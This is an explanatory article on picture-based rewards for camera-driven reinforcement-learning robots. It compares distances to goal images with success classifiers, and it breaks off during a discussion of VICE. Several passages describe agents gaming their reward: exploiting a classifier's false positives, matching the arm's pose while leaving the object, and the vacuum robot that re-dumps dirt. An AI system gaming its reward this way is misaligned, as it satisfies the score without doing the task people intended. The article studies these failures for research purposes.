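# Success classifiers and goal-image distances as rewards for vision-based agents

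## Telling an agent what to achieve with pictures

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that rates the result, called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward. Somebody has to supply the rule that produces the reward, and for an agent that works from a camera, a person can do this with pictures. One option is a goal image, a single picture of the desired outcome. The reward rises as the camera view gets closer to it. The other option is a set of success examples, several pictures of different outcomes that all count as success. A neural network called a success classifier learns from these examples to score how much any new view looks like success, and that score serves as the reward.

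Either method can miss what the person had in mind. The question is which kind of picture-based reward leads the agent to do what the person meant, and how many examples, labels and errors that takes. Much of the evidence comes from robot arms doing small household jobs. In a typical one, from *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a real arm pushes a mug onto a coaster.

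### Why the reward is hard to write

At each step the agent receives an observation (here a camera image) and chooses an action (here a small movement of the gripper). The rule by which it chooses, usually a neural network, is its policy. A run of a fixed number of steps is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions along the way is a trajectory. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write the aim of training as making this quantity as large as possible:

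$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the less later rewards count. The agent can learn what the person wants only through $r_t$, because no teacher points out the right action. If the reward arrives only at the end, as the result does in chess, the learning algorithm also has to work out which earlier actions contributed to it.

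A programmer who had the coordinates of the mug and the coaster could write this reward in one line: 1 if the mug lies inside the coaster, 0 otherwise. The arm in the experiment by Singh and colleagues had neither these coordinates nor the angles of its own joints. It observed only a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, or 21,168 numbers. To compute the reward from those numbers, a program must first find the mug, which is a computer-vision project of the kind that learning from raw images was meant to avoid.

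A picture can also leave out part of the state, which is the actual arrangement of things on the table. In the problem setup of *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the agent receives only an image of the state. Researchers often assume for convenience that the observation reveals the state, a simplification that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) spells out. This assumption is false when a mug is hidden behind the gripper. Any reward computed from a single picture will therefore be the same for two states that look alike.

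Robotics groups have mostly worked around the problem by adding sensors. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) lists a thermal camera or a scale to judge pouring, motion capture to follow a pancake, and an accelerometer on a door handle. Each sensor measures a proxy for success at one task, and the next task needs a different sensor.

A reward that is easy to write can also be the wrong one. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats a textbook example: a vacuum robot rewarded for picking up dirt could dump the dirt back on the floor and pick it up again. Singh and colleagues showed a milder version of the problem in a task where an arm had to drape a cloth over a box. As a comparison, they trained the arm on a hand-written reward based only on the distance between the gripper and a target position.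 Because this reward ignored the cloth, the gripper moved straight to the target without draping it.

A person can usually tell whether the job is done by glancing at the table. But a training run produces tens or hundreds of thousands of images, too many for anyone to judge one by one. Picture-based rewards extend a few human judgements, made mostly in advance, to all of those images.

### Encoders, world models and the two uses of a reward

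Raw pixels are awkward for comparing scenes, so many methods first pass the image through an encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers called a latent vector, which is a point in a latent space. Xie and colleagues trained an autoencoder to reproduce colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers) after passing them through a layer of only 50 units, and used that layer's 50 outputs as the latent vector. The small layer is meant to make the network keep information about the objects and discard noise, but the training doesn't specify which objects matter for the task.

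Latent vectors usually contain fewer numbers than the image, but not always. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) used an encoder that turns each frame of 256 by 256 pixels into a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each. The grid holds about 360,000 numbers, while the colour image has fewer than 200,000. The encoder offers a different description of the frame rather than a shorter one. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the latent vectors of masked parts. This training favours what is predictable in a scene, such as the path of a moving object, over details like the exact place of every leaf on a tree.

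An encoder becomes more useful when paired with a predictor, a second network that takes the current latent vector and an action and outputs the next latent vector. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) defines a latent world model as this pair. Other world models predict the next image instead. The predictor can simulate a series of actions without moving a robot by feeding each output back in with the next action.

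A reward can be used in two ways. One is trial-and-error learning, in which the agent acts in the real world or a simulator, the reward rule scores the camera images, and the algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring images become more frequent. This produces a policy for one task, but it requires practice. Singh and colleagues needed about 6,200 steps, or 90 minutes of robot time, for the mug, and about four hours for the cloth.

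In planning, the reward scores futures that the world model predicts. Assran and colleagues trained their predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with the arm's movements attached but no labels for task or success. A person then hands the system a goal image, and at every step it goes through this loop:

1. Encode the current camera image and the goal image.
2. Draw many candidate action sequences at random, and let the predictor compute where each would lead.
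3. Score each predicted end point, keep the best few sequences, and draw new candidates close to those. Repeat this several times (the procedure goes by the name of cross-entropy method).
4. Carry out the first action of the sequence that comes out, take a new picture, and start again.

The search looks for the actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ that minimise $C(\hat z_T)$, where $\hat z_T$ is the predicted latent vector after the last action and $C$ is a cost (a reward with its sign reversed). According to *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026), this use has become common, partly because it needs only a goal image once the world model exists. $C$ is usually the distance to the encoded goal image, but a success classifier can replace that distance because the cost is separate from the world model. Xie and colleagues used their classifier with a planner on a real arm and with reinforcement learning in simulation.

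Planning needs far less practice on the task itself, but it adds a source of error. Gammelli and colleagues warn that an optimiser will exploit mistakes in the model and pick plans that are predicted to do very well but fail in reality. So a bad outcome can come from a wrong prediction or a wrong score, and it takes some care to tell which. When Xie and colleagues sorted their method's failures on single arrangement tasks, they blamed the classifier if it had accepted a failed outcome or rejected a correct plan, and the planner otherwise. They attributed about half of the failures to the planner and its predictions. The success rate in a planning experiment is therefore a rather imprecise measure of how good the reward was.

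### Demonstrations, goal images and success examples

A demonstration, which records the whole task including the actions, is the most complete guidance a person can give an agent. In robotics, people usually record one by guiding the arm by hand or steering it by remote control. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy such recordings, and inverse reinforcement learning uses them to infer a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Fu and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which show how to do a task, from pictures of outcomes, which show only the desired result. Someone who has never operated a robot arm can still provide these pictures, for example by putting a mug on a coaster and photographing it.

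Singh and colleagues see a second drawback to demonstrations. Reinforcement learning is attractive because the agent finds its own way of doing things, and a demonstration removes much of that freedom. This seems right for tasks where the route is unimportant. But a full mug has to be carried upright, and a picture of the end state doesn't show that, so a person who supplies only outcomes gives up control over how the agent reaches them.

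A goal image takes the least effort to provide of the three. It shows what Xie and colleagues call "one instance of success". If the goal is to put a mug on a coaster, the image also shows the handle pointing left, the arm parked in the corner, and a spoon that happened to lie on the table. The person knows that only the mug being on the coaster matters, but an agent can't tell that from the picture alone.

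In practice, a series of goal images can resemble a demonstration. For the task of picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere, Assran and colleagues gave their planner three images in order. The planner had 4 steps to pursue an image of the object in the gripper, 10 for an image of the object near its destination, and 4 for the final goal. The images show outcomes without actions, but together they specify much of how to do the task.

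Success examples are several pictures of finished jobs, again without the actions that led to them. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), a plain-language account of the robot experiments, describes tasks that can be specified this way, such as pouring a certain amount of wine, or folding clothes or setting a table in a particular way. Unlike a single picture, a set can show what varies between successes. If the arm is in a different place in every photograph while the mug is always on the coaster, a network has some basis for ignoring the arm. A set can also cover results that no single image represents, such as a book in any one of several free slots on a shelf.

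Training a success classifier takes more photographs than specifying a task with a single goal image. For each task on the real arm, Singh and colleagues supplied 80 success examples and then answered between 25 and 75 yes-or-no questions about images from the robot's practice. Xie and colleagues used only five examples per new task, but after training the classifier on 122 other arrangement tasks, with 5,490 labelled images in total. Counting only the pictures for the new task can therefore leave out most of the labelling.

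### False positives and false negatives

A classifier learns to tell positives, observations labeled "success", from negatives, observations labeled "not success". The success examples are the positives. The negatives can be photographs the person takes of the mug standing elsewhere, or they can come from the agent's own attempts, as in variational inverse control with events (VICE), a method by Fu and colleagues.

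After training, the classifier gives any new image a score between 0 and 1. Singh and colleagues counted the mug task as done only if the mug stood completely within the coaster. With that standard, and a high score read as a verdict of success, four things can happen:

| What is on the table | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Mug completely within the coaster | True positive: the agent earns reward for a finished job | False negative: the agent gets little or nothing for a finished job |
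| Mug beside the coaster, or partly over its edge | False positive: the agent earns reward for a failure | True negative: the agent gets little or nothing for a failure |

The designer chooses the threshold that separates high scores from low ones. Xie and colleagues gave no reward for scores below a threshold because they did not trust their network's middling scores. Raising such a threshold reduces false positives but usually increases false negatives.

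A false negative withholds reward that the agent had earned, which may slow learning or leave the agent with a narrower range of solutions than the person would have accepted. A false positive is worse, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores high, and the agent can end up spending its time in situations that the classifier wrongly accepts, even if such mistakes are rare. Researchers call this classifier exploitation. A wrong "yes" matters less in ordinary image recognition, where the classifier's answers don't affect which photographs it sees. A classifier's accuracy on a fixed set of test photographs is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work as a reward.

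A distance to a goal image uses no labels, so the four terms do not strictly apply to it, but it can still rank outcomes wrongly. Suppose the goal image shows the mug on the coaster and the arm folded away to the left. An image with the arm in that position and the mug a few centimetres off the coaster may well be closer to the goal image, pixel for pixel, than one with the mug in place and the arm stretched across the table. To avoid the same problem in their classifier, Xie and colleagues placed the arm at random in its training photographs, because a good objective for arranging objects should ignore where the arm is.

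## Reward as distance to one goal image

It takes little machinery to turn a goal image into a reward. The program passes the goal image $g$ through an encoder $f$ once and stores the resulting numbers. It then encodes every new camera image $s$ in the same way, subtracts one list of numbers from the other, and measures the size of the difference:

$$r(s) = -\lVert f(s) - f(g)\rVert$$

The reward is 0 if the two encodings are identical and becomes more negative as they move apart. Designers choose the distance measure, such as Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) or L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences). *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the squared Euclidean distance, and Assran and colleagues use L1. In both systems, the planner minimizes the distance from a plan's predicted end point to the goal.

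### Pixels and latent vectors

The simplest version uses no encoder and compares the current image with the goal image pixel by pixel. This needs no training, but it gives every pixel the same weight. In an image of 84 by 84 pixels, a mug that covers 10 by 10 pixels takes up 1.4% of the area. Moving the mug changes only the pixels it leaves and the pixels it newly covers, which make up less than 3% of the image. A shadow across the table can change more. Once the mug no longer overlaps its place in the goal image, pushing it further away across a plain table doesn't change the pixel distance.

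A latent distance can do better if the encoder captures where objects are and ignores changes in lighting. Zhou and colleagues trained world models on DINOv2, a pre-trained network that outputs a vector for each small patch of an image, and, for comparison, on encoders that compress the whole image into a single vector. In a simple maze, the success rate was 98% with patch vectors and 96% with a single vector from the same family of networks. In PushT, a simulated task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose, it fell from 90% to 44%. Zhou and colleagues think the single vector loses spatial detail. Changing the encoder also changed what the world model had to predict, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the distance.

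### What the formula assumes

With any encoder, the formula counts every encoded feature as relevant, in proportion to its numerical scale. It also defines success as a single point, the encoding of the goal image.

An invented example shows the consequences. A robot has to put a book into a shelf, and either of two free slots will do. Suppose the encoder outputs only three numbers: the book's position along the shelf, how far the book is in (0 for in front of the shelf, 1 for fully inserted), and the position of the arm. The goal image shows the book in the first slot with the arm at rest, which the encoder turns into (0, 1, 0). Here are three other outcomes:

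| Outcome | Features | Person's verdict | Distance to the goal image | Distance to the nearer of two goal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book in front of the first slot, arm at rest | (0, 0, 0) | Failure | 1 | 1 |
| Book in the first slot, arm elsewhere | (0, 1, 2) | Success | 2 | 2 |
| Book in the second slot, arm at rest | (4, 1, 0) | Success | 4 | 0 |

With one goal image, the failure gets a reward of −1 and the successes get −2 and −4. The only outcome the person would reject therefore gets the highest reward of the three, although an exact match with the goal image would get the highest reward overall.

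The ranking depends on the units. If the encoder measured insertion depth in centimetres and the shelf were 20 cm deep, the failure would be at distance 20 and the two successes would stay at 2 and 4, so all three would rank correctly. In a real latent space, the encoder's training sets these scales without regard to what the person cares about.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the person adds a second goal image, (4, 1, 0), and the program uses the distance to whichever goal is closer:

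$$r(s) = -\min_i \lVert f(s) - f(g_i)\rVert$$

This completely fixes the second slot, but the book in the first slot with the arm elsewhere still scores worse than the failure. A third picture with the arm at position 2 would fix only that case. The arm can stop in many places, and each slot needs a picture for each one, so ten arm positions and two slots require 20 pictures.

Rescaling is a simpler fix for the arm. Multiplying the arm feature by anything below one half would make the success with the arm elsewhere score better than the failure. But someone has to know which numbers describe the arm, and in a latent space there may be hundreds of thousands of numbers, all unlabelled. For the slots, rescaling can't replace a second picture. Suppose the person wants to keep a slot at position 2 free. With a single goal at position 0, a book in that slot scores better than a book in the permitted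 slot at position 4, whatever the scale.

Xie and colleagues compared their classifier with pixel and latent distances, using the minimum distance to any of five success images. They expected latent distance to work better than pixel distance, but argued that neither can capture invariance to changes that don't affect whether the task is done, such as a different arm position.

### A new goal at any time

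Despite these problems, distance rewards are attractive because the person supplies one picture and nobody trains a reward. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) points out that a planner can switch to a new goal image without a new reward predictor. A classifier that recognises a mug on a coaster is useless for shelving a book, but a planner with a distance cost needs only a picture of the shelved book, provided its world model can predict what happens to books.

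A goal-conditioned policy offers the same flexibility without a search at every step. The policy is a network that takes the current image and a goal image and outputs an action, so it can serve many goals. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (RIG), by Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), is an early example that learned from a distance reward. RIG trained an autoencoder on camera images and used the negative distance between the latent vectors of the current and goal images as the reward. During training, RIG drew goals at random from the latent space, so a person had to provide a goal image only after training.

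Goal-conditioned policies can also learn by imitation, without a reward. To have such a policy to compare with their planner, Assran and colleagues took Octo, a robot policy pre-trained on more than a million recorded trajectories, and fine-tuned it on random segments of robot recordings. In each segment, they used a frame up to 20 steps ahead as the goal, a technique called hindsight relabelling. The recorded actions had led to that frame, so the policy could learn from them even if the person steering the robot had been trying to do something else.

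Making the single goal image can take more work than it seems. For tests on a real arm in *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) ran the robot through a fixed motion, placed the object in the grasping position by hand, and recorded the goal image there. The arm accounts for much of the distance between images, which helps the planner when the goal image shows exactly where the arm should end up. A photo of just a book on a shelf doesn't give the planner this help because it doesn't show the arm.

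### What planners achieve with a distance cost

Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM without any reward and tested it in six simulated environments. In four of them, they drew 50 pairs of start and goal states. The planner reached the goal in 98% of cases in a maze, 96% in a room with a dividing wall, 92% with a simulated arm and 90% in PushT. In the other two, which involved a rope and a heap of particles, they measured how far the final shape was from the goal shape, and DINO-WM came closer than the three other world models they tested. Its success rate at pushing fell to 34% with unfamiliar object shapes.

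In these tests the task is to reproduce the state in the goal image, so the assumption that only one state counts as success holds. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how well this reward would work on tasks like the bookshelf, where the person would accept many different states.

Assran and colleagues moved to real robots with V-JEPA 2-AC, which combines their video encoder with the predictor they trained on robot recordings. They tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with 10 trials per task in each. These are the average success rates:

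| Task | Goal images | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 1 | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 1 | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 3 | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

The distance works best when the task is only to move the arm to a position. In three reaching tests, the gripper moved closer to its target with every step and ended within 4 cm of it. For one of these tests, Assran and colleagues computed the distance for many possible movements, and it was smallest for a movement in the right direction but about half the correct length. A robot can tolerate this error if it plans again after each step. Grasping is harder because a small error makes the fingers miss the rim of the cup. The measured success rates are fairly rough, though. The arm grasped the box in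 only 25% of the grasping trials but placed it in 65% of separate trials, which also required grasping it first.

The planner took 16 seconds to choose each action, and Assran and colleagues had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well across their experiments.

Picking up and placing an object is harder with only the last of the three images. The arm must first move to the object, which may take it away from its position in the image, and this move scores badly in a plan that looks only a short way ahead. Zholus and colleagues used only a final image. They trained their RoboJEPA models on 23 robot datasets with 6,692 hours of recorded actions, and the models plan towards the image using the L1 distance. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials, compared with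 65% to 80% for V-JEPA 2-AC on pick-and-place. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different cameras and set-ups, but the missing sub-goals probably explain much of the gap.

### Matching the arm and leaving the object

A distance reward is at most 0, and the state in the goal image earns 0. An agent games the reward by collecting the part that is easy to get. In the shelf example, suppose the book stands in front of the first slot and the arm is at position 2. The distance to the goal is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. If the arm returns to rest, the distance drops to 1, even though the book hasn't moved. To push the book in, the arm has to leave rest again, and halfway through the push the features might be (0, 0.5, 1.5), at a distance of about 1.58. The reward falls before it rises, so a planner with a short horizon, or a learner that has never seen the job finished, will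 tend to leave the arm at rest.

*Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) reports that pixel distance commonly fails in robot planning because the arm and its shadows dominate it, so the planner matches the arm's position and ignores smaller objects. In one remedy, a person clicks on a point on the object and on the place where it should go. A video-prediction model then estimates where that point will move under each plan, and the cost is its expected distance from the destination. This removes the arm from the cost, since only the chosen point is measured. This method works only for goals that a person can express as points to move.

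A simulated pushing task by Zholus and colleagues shows that a planner can sometimes overcome the problem with better predictions. The arm has the same pose in the start and goal images, so moving it can reduce the distance to the goal image only if it also moves the object. Models trained with less than about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations never succeeded, even though success only required the object to move towards its target. Models with more training did succeed with the same encoder and the same kind of distance, so the earlier failures were at least partly due to poor prediction.

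The distance can be unreliable even when the arm is removed from the images. In *DOCK* (2026), a study of object-centred representations for robots, planning with distances between the features of frozen encoders solved at most 9 of 21 tasks on images without an arm, and left the object 30 cm or more from its goal on average. Planning with a learned cost that focuses on the object solved 15, as many as the study's best-case reference. A likely reason is that most image patches show background, and small differences across many patches can outweigh a large difference in the few that show the object.

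An encoder can also fail to represent the object, and then no distance in its latent space can favour the right outcome. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in LeWorldModel, a small world model that trains its encoder and predictor together. The model solves PushT in 98% of trials but succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials on a new test with several small objects. Strohm and colleagues could not recover the positions of the pusher or the objects from the latent vectors, and the planning cost was nearly flat. Their explanation is that the pusher rarely hits anything during training, so an encoder that leaves out all the moving parts loses little prediction accuracy.

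The encoder was repaired by also training it so that a small extra network could work out the action from two consecutive latent vectors. This raised average success to 35%, but the easiest scenes, where the pusher only has to reach a zone, pull that average up. The model solved 99% of them, 16% of the hard pushing scenes and none of the hardest. A frozen DINOv2 encoder without the repair gave about 5%.

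### When a smaller distance is not progress

Even if the encoder records everything relevant, a lower distance to the goal image may not mean that the agent is making progress. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Joyjeet Singh, 2026) compared latent and true distances in LeWorldModel for a simulated agent that moves between two rooms. For positions less than 20 units apart, the latent distance tracked the true distance fairly well. The latent distance stopped rising at about 80 units and declined slightly beyond about 120, so an agent far from its goal could reduce it by moving farther away. In 26 of 37 failed attempts at distant goals, the agent ended farther from the goal than it began.

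The latent vectors encoded the agent's position almost perfectly. When Joyjeet Singh read out that position and used ordinary distance between positions as the cost, success on distant goals rose from 26% to 88%, with no change to the encoder or the predictor. The experiment used one toy environment and a single training run per model, although the original developers' released model had the same flaw. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) provides some further support, reporting that L1 distances give weak guidance far from the goal in planning for a robot arm.

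Straight-line distance between positions still ignores the wall between the rooms, which the agent can pass only through a door. A model that estimates the number of steps to the goal can account for the detour, and using its estimate instead of the distance raised success to 98% in the same test. Yu (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, likewise replaced the latent distance with a learned estimate of the time to the goal and raised average success on four benchmarks from 32.7% to 63.0%. The person still supplies only one picture, but someone now has to train the model that makes the estimate.

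## Reward from a classifier trained on examples of success

A distance reward counts every encoded difference from one picture against the agent. A success classifier learns which differences matter from its success examples and negatives. Training pushes its score $D(s)$ for an image $s$ up on the success examples and down on the negatives by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}[\log D(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[\log(1-D(s))]$$

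Here $p$ is the density of the success examples, meaning how common each state is among them, and $q$ is the density of the negatives. The two averages have equal weight, so the classes are balanced even if one has more images.

### What the score means

The ideal score can be worked out one state at a time. A state contributes $p(s)\log D(s)+q(s)\log(1-D(s))$ to the total, and this is largest at

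$$D(s)=\frac{p(s)}{p(s)+q(s)}$$

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proved this for a generator network that produces images and a discriminator network that learns to tell them from real ones. A success classifier is a discriminator with success examples in place of the real images and negatives in place of the generated ones.

Suppose a state makes up 20% of the success examples and 5% of the negatives. The ideal classifier gives it a score of 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8. This means that in an equal mix of the two sets, 80% of the images showing this state come from the success examples, not that the state is a success 80% of the time. If the state made up 20% of the negatives instead, its score would be 0.5. At 60%, it would be 0.25, even though what counts as success hasn't changed.

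The score also depends on the balance of the classes. With ten negatives for every success example and no reweighting, the state that scored 0.8 would score 0.20/(0.20 + 10 × 0.05), or about 0.29.

The odds $D/(1-D)$ are often more convenient than the score, because with balanced classes they equal the density ratio $p/q$, which is 4 in the first example. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) uses this to obtain the ratio without estimating either density, which would be very hard for images. The logarithm of the odds can serve as a reward. It is 1.39 for the example state, 0 for a state equally common in both sets, and negative for a state more common among the negatives.

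For a state that occurs in neither set, the formula gives 0/0, and the proof by Goodfellow and colleagues leaves the ideal classifier undefined there. A real network still outputs a number. If neither set contains a book lying flat on top of the shelf, the network extrapolates a score for that image from the images it was trained on, and the score could be high. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, that a verdict can reject only the failed endings that its negative examples cover. If all the negative examples show an empty slot, the classifier may not learn to reject the wrong book in the right slot.

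Some recent robot systems convert the classifier's score into a binary reward. *PAKT* (2026) trains one classifier for each of four assembly tasks, such as inserting a peg or a memory module, and gives a reward of 1 if the score is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise. *LAMP* (2026), which trains a robot hand, uses a threshold of 0.90. An operator marks the successful states, and the other states the robot visited serve as negatives. For an ideal classifier with balanced classes, a score above 0.85 means a state is more than about 5.7 times as common among the successes as among the negatives, and a score above 0.90 means more than 9 times. So a threshold of 0.90 does not guarantee that 90% of the accepted states are successes.

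### Why the examples don't determine the probability of success

A person might still hope to recover the probability of success from the examples. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, show that this is impossible without a further assumption. Let $p_U(s)$ be how often the person who collected the examples was in state $s$, whether or not it was a success. Bayes' rule then gives

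$$P(\text{success}\mid s)=\frac{p(s)}{p_U(s)}\,P_U(\text{success})$$

where $P_U(\text{success})$ is the overall share of the person's states that were successes. Suppose this share is one half, and state $s$ makes up 20% of the success examples. If the person was in $s$ 10% of the time, $s$ was always a success. If they were in it 20% of the time, it was a success half the time, and at 40% it was a success a quarter of the time. The success examples are the same in all three cases.

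The usual solution is to assume that the person visited each state as often as it occurs among the negatives, so that $p_U=q$. The classifier's odds are then proportional to the probability of success. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that earlier methods made this assumption without stating it. The assumption is doubtful because a robot early in its training spends most of its time in states that a person would rarely produce. Their own method, which predicts future success directly without a separate reward, also starts from this assumption, but they report that the method worked in experiments that violated it.

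For a task with a clear criterion, such as a mug standing completely within a coaster, the probability of success is either 1 or 0. If the ideal classifier's odds differ between two successful arrangements, the difference comes only from how often each arrangement occurs in the two sets.

### Success as an event

VICE, the method by Fu and colleagues, describes success as a binary event $e_t$ that either happens at step $t$ or doesn't. The reward is the logarithm of its probability:

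$$r(s_t,a_t)=\log p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The reward is 0 for an event that is certain, −0.69 for one with probability 0.5, and −4.6 for one with probability 0.01. Because the agent needs only the probability and never has to observe whether the event happened, this reward suits a robot that has to judge success from a camera.

Any reward with an upper limit fits this description. Subtracting the maximum makes the reward 0 or less, and $e^{r}$ is then a valid probability. A distance reward of $-d$, for example, corresponds to an event with probability $e^{-d}$. The translation adds no information about the task, but it does let the person choose when the event should happen. Fu and colleagues offer three such choices, which they call queries:

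- ALL asks for the event at every step. It suits tasks such as keeping a unicycle balanced or a car free of collisions.
- AT asks for the event at one particular step $t^*$, such as the end of an episode.
- ANY asks for the event at least once, at any step. It suits tasks such as reaching a place.

Each query has a backup equation, which calculates the value of an action from the value of the state that follows it. Let $Q(s_t,a_t)$ be the log-probability of satisfying the query from step $t$ onwards after taking action $a_t$. Let $V(s)=\log\int e^{Q(s,a)}\,da$ be the corresponding value of a state before the agent chooses an action, up to a constant. For ALL, the equation is

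$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\log p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)+\log\mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\!\left[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\right]$$

The sum of logarithms corresponds to a product of probabilities, because the event has to happen now and at every later step. AT uses the same equation, but the first term appears only at step $t^*$. For ANY, the event can happen now or, failing that, later:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\log\!\left(p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)+p(e_t=0\mid s_t,a_t)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\!\left[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\right]\right)$$

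Consider two trajectories of three steps. In the first, the event has probability 0.5 at each step. In the second, it has probability 0.95 at the first step and 0.05 at the other two. To compute ANY for the second trajectory, start at the end, where the probability is 0.05. One step earlier it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, and at the first step it is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.0975, or about 0.955. These are the results for each query:

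| Event probabilities | ALL | AT step 3 | ANY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.0024 | 0.05 | 0.955 |

ALL strongly favours the first trajectory, and ANY favours the second. AT favours the first if the chosen step is the last, but the second if it is step 1. An agent that added up the probabilities as rewards would get 1.5 for the first trajectory and 1.05 for the second, so it would prefer the first even if the person wanted the event to happen only once.

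The ANY equation treats the events at different steps as independent, given the states and actions, which is a weakness if the probabilities come from a classifier. An agent that stays for 60 steps in a state with a score of 0.05 gets an ANY probability of $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 0.95. But if the 0.05 reflects uncertainty about whether that state counts as success, staying there for 60 steps doesn't make success any more likely.

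If the event probabilities are all 0 or 1, ANY leads to the same policy as a common set-up in which reaching the goal earns the agent a reward of 1 and ends the episode. LAMP similarly gives the robot its reward and ends the episode when its classifier's score passes 0.90.

### From the queries to a policy

The backup equations are exact, but practical only for small problems with known dynamics. For larger problems, Fu and colleagues train the policy on sampled trajectories to maximise the average log-probability of satisfying the query, plus a bonus for keeping its actions random. This also corrects a flaw in the exact equations, which produce policies that are too optimistic about chance. Those equations are conditioned on the query being satisfied, which makes lucky outcomes seem more likely than they are.

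The correction has a drawback, because maximizing the average log-probability of success can lower the success rate. Suppose one action leads to a success probability of either 0.98 or 0.02, with equal chance, and another always leads to 0.4. The first action succeeds half the time, but its average log-probability is −1.97, compared with −0.92 for the second. Leaving aside the bonus for randomness, the trained policy will pick the second action and succeed only 40% of the time.

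### What ALL and ANY do in practice

Fu and colleagues compared ALL and ANY on two simulated tasks. In HalfCheetah, a running robot with six joints has to reach a target position. In Lobber, a robot arm has to throw a block to a goal. To study the queries separately from any errors in learning, they set the event probabilities by hand, so that the probability is 1 at the target and falls with distance. For HalfCheetah it was $e^{-d}$, so the ALL query there amounts to an ordinary distance reward computed from true positions. The results are means over five trials, with what are presumably standard deviations in brackets:

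| Task and query | Average distance to goal | Minimum distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ANY | 1.35 (0.20) | 0.97 (0.46) |
| HalfCheetah, ALL | 1.33 (0.16) | 2.01 (0.48) |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 8.95 (5.37) | 5.41 (2.67) |
| Lobber, ANY | 0.61 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.20) |
| Lobber, ALL | 0.59 (0.11) | 0.36 (0.21) |
| Lobber, random policy | 0.93 (0.01) | 0.91 (0.01) |

The average distances are nearly the same for the two queries, but ANY has the smaller minimum distance in both tasks. For ALL in HalfCheetah, however, the printed minimum distance of 2.01 is larger than the average of 1.33, so either there is a misprint or the two columns measure different things. Only Lobber is left for comparing the minimum distances, and the difference there is 0.11, about half the spread between trials.

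The videos are more convincing evidence than the numbers that ANY and ALL lead to the behavior the equations predict. According to Fu and colleagues' project page, the arm trained with ANY tends to throw the block through the goal, which gives the block the best chance of being there at least once. The arm trained with ALL makes a short toss that leaves the block near the goal, but the block reaches the goal less often.

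Fu and colleagues expect ANY to be the most widely useful query, since people often don't care when a goal is reached. For household jobs, AT, applied to the last step, seems a better match. ANY is satisfied even if a mug slides across the coaster and falls off the table, and ALL penalises the agent for every step it spends fetching the mug.

The choice of query mattered much less when VICE learned the event probabilities from success examples. Fu and colleagues tested this in a maze, with a four-legged robot that had to crawl to a goal, and with an arm that pushed an object. With ALL and ANY respectively, the final distances to the goal were 0.20 and 0.23 in the maze, 0.64 and 0.62 for the crawling robot, and 0.09 and 0.11 for the arm. One reason may be that in these tasks an agent can satisfy both queries by staying at the goal. The final distance also doesn't measure what happened along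 the way.

### Learning the event probabilities

Most people can't write a formula for the probability that an image shows a finished task, so VICE learns it from examples. VICE builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The maximum-entropy version assumes that, in a deterministic environment, an expert produces each trajectory with probability proportional to $\exp(\sum_t r_t)$ (ignoring discounting). It then looks for the reward that makes the recorded demonstrations most likely.

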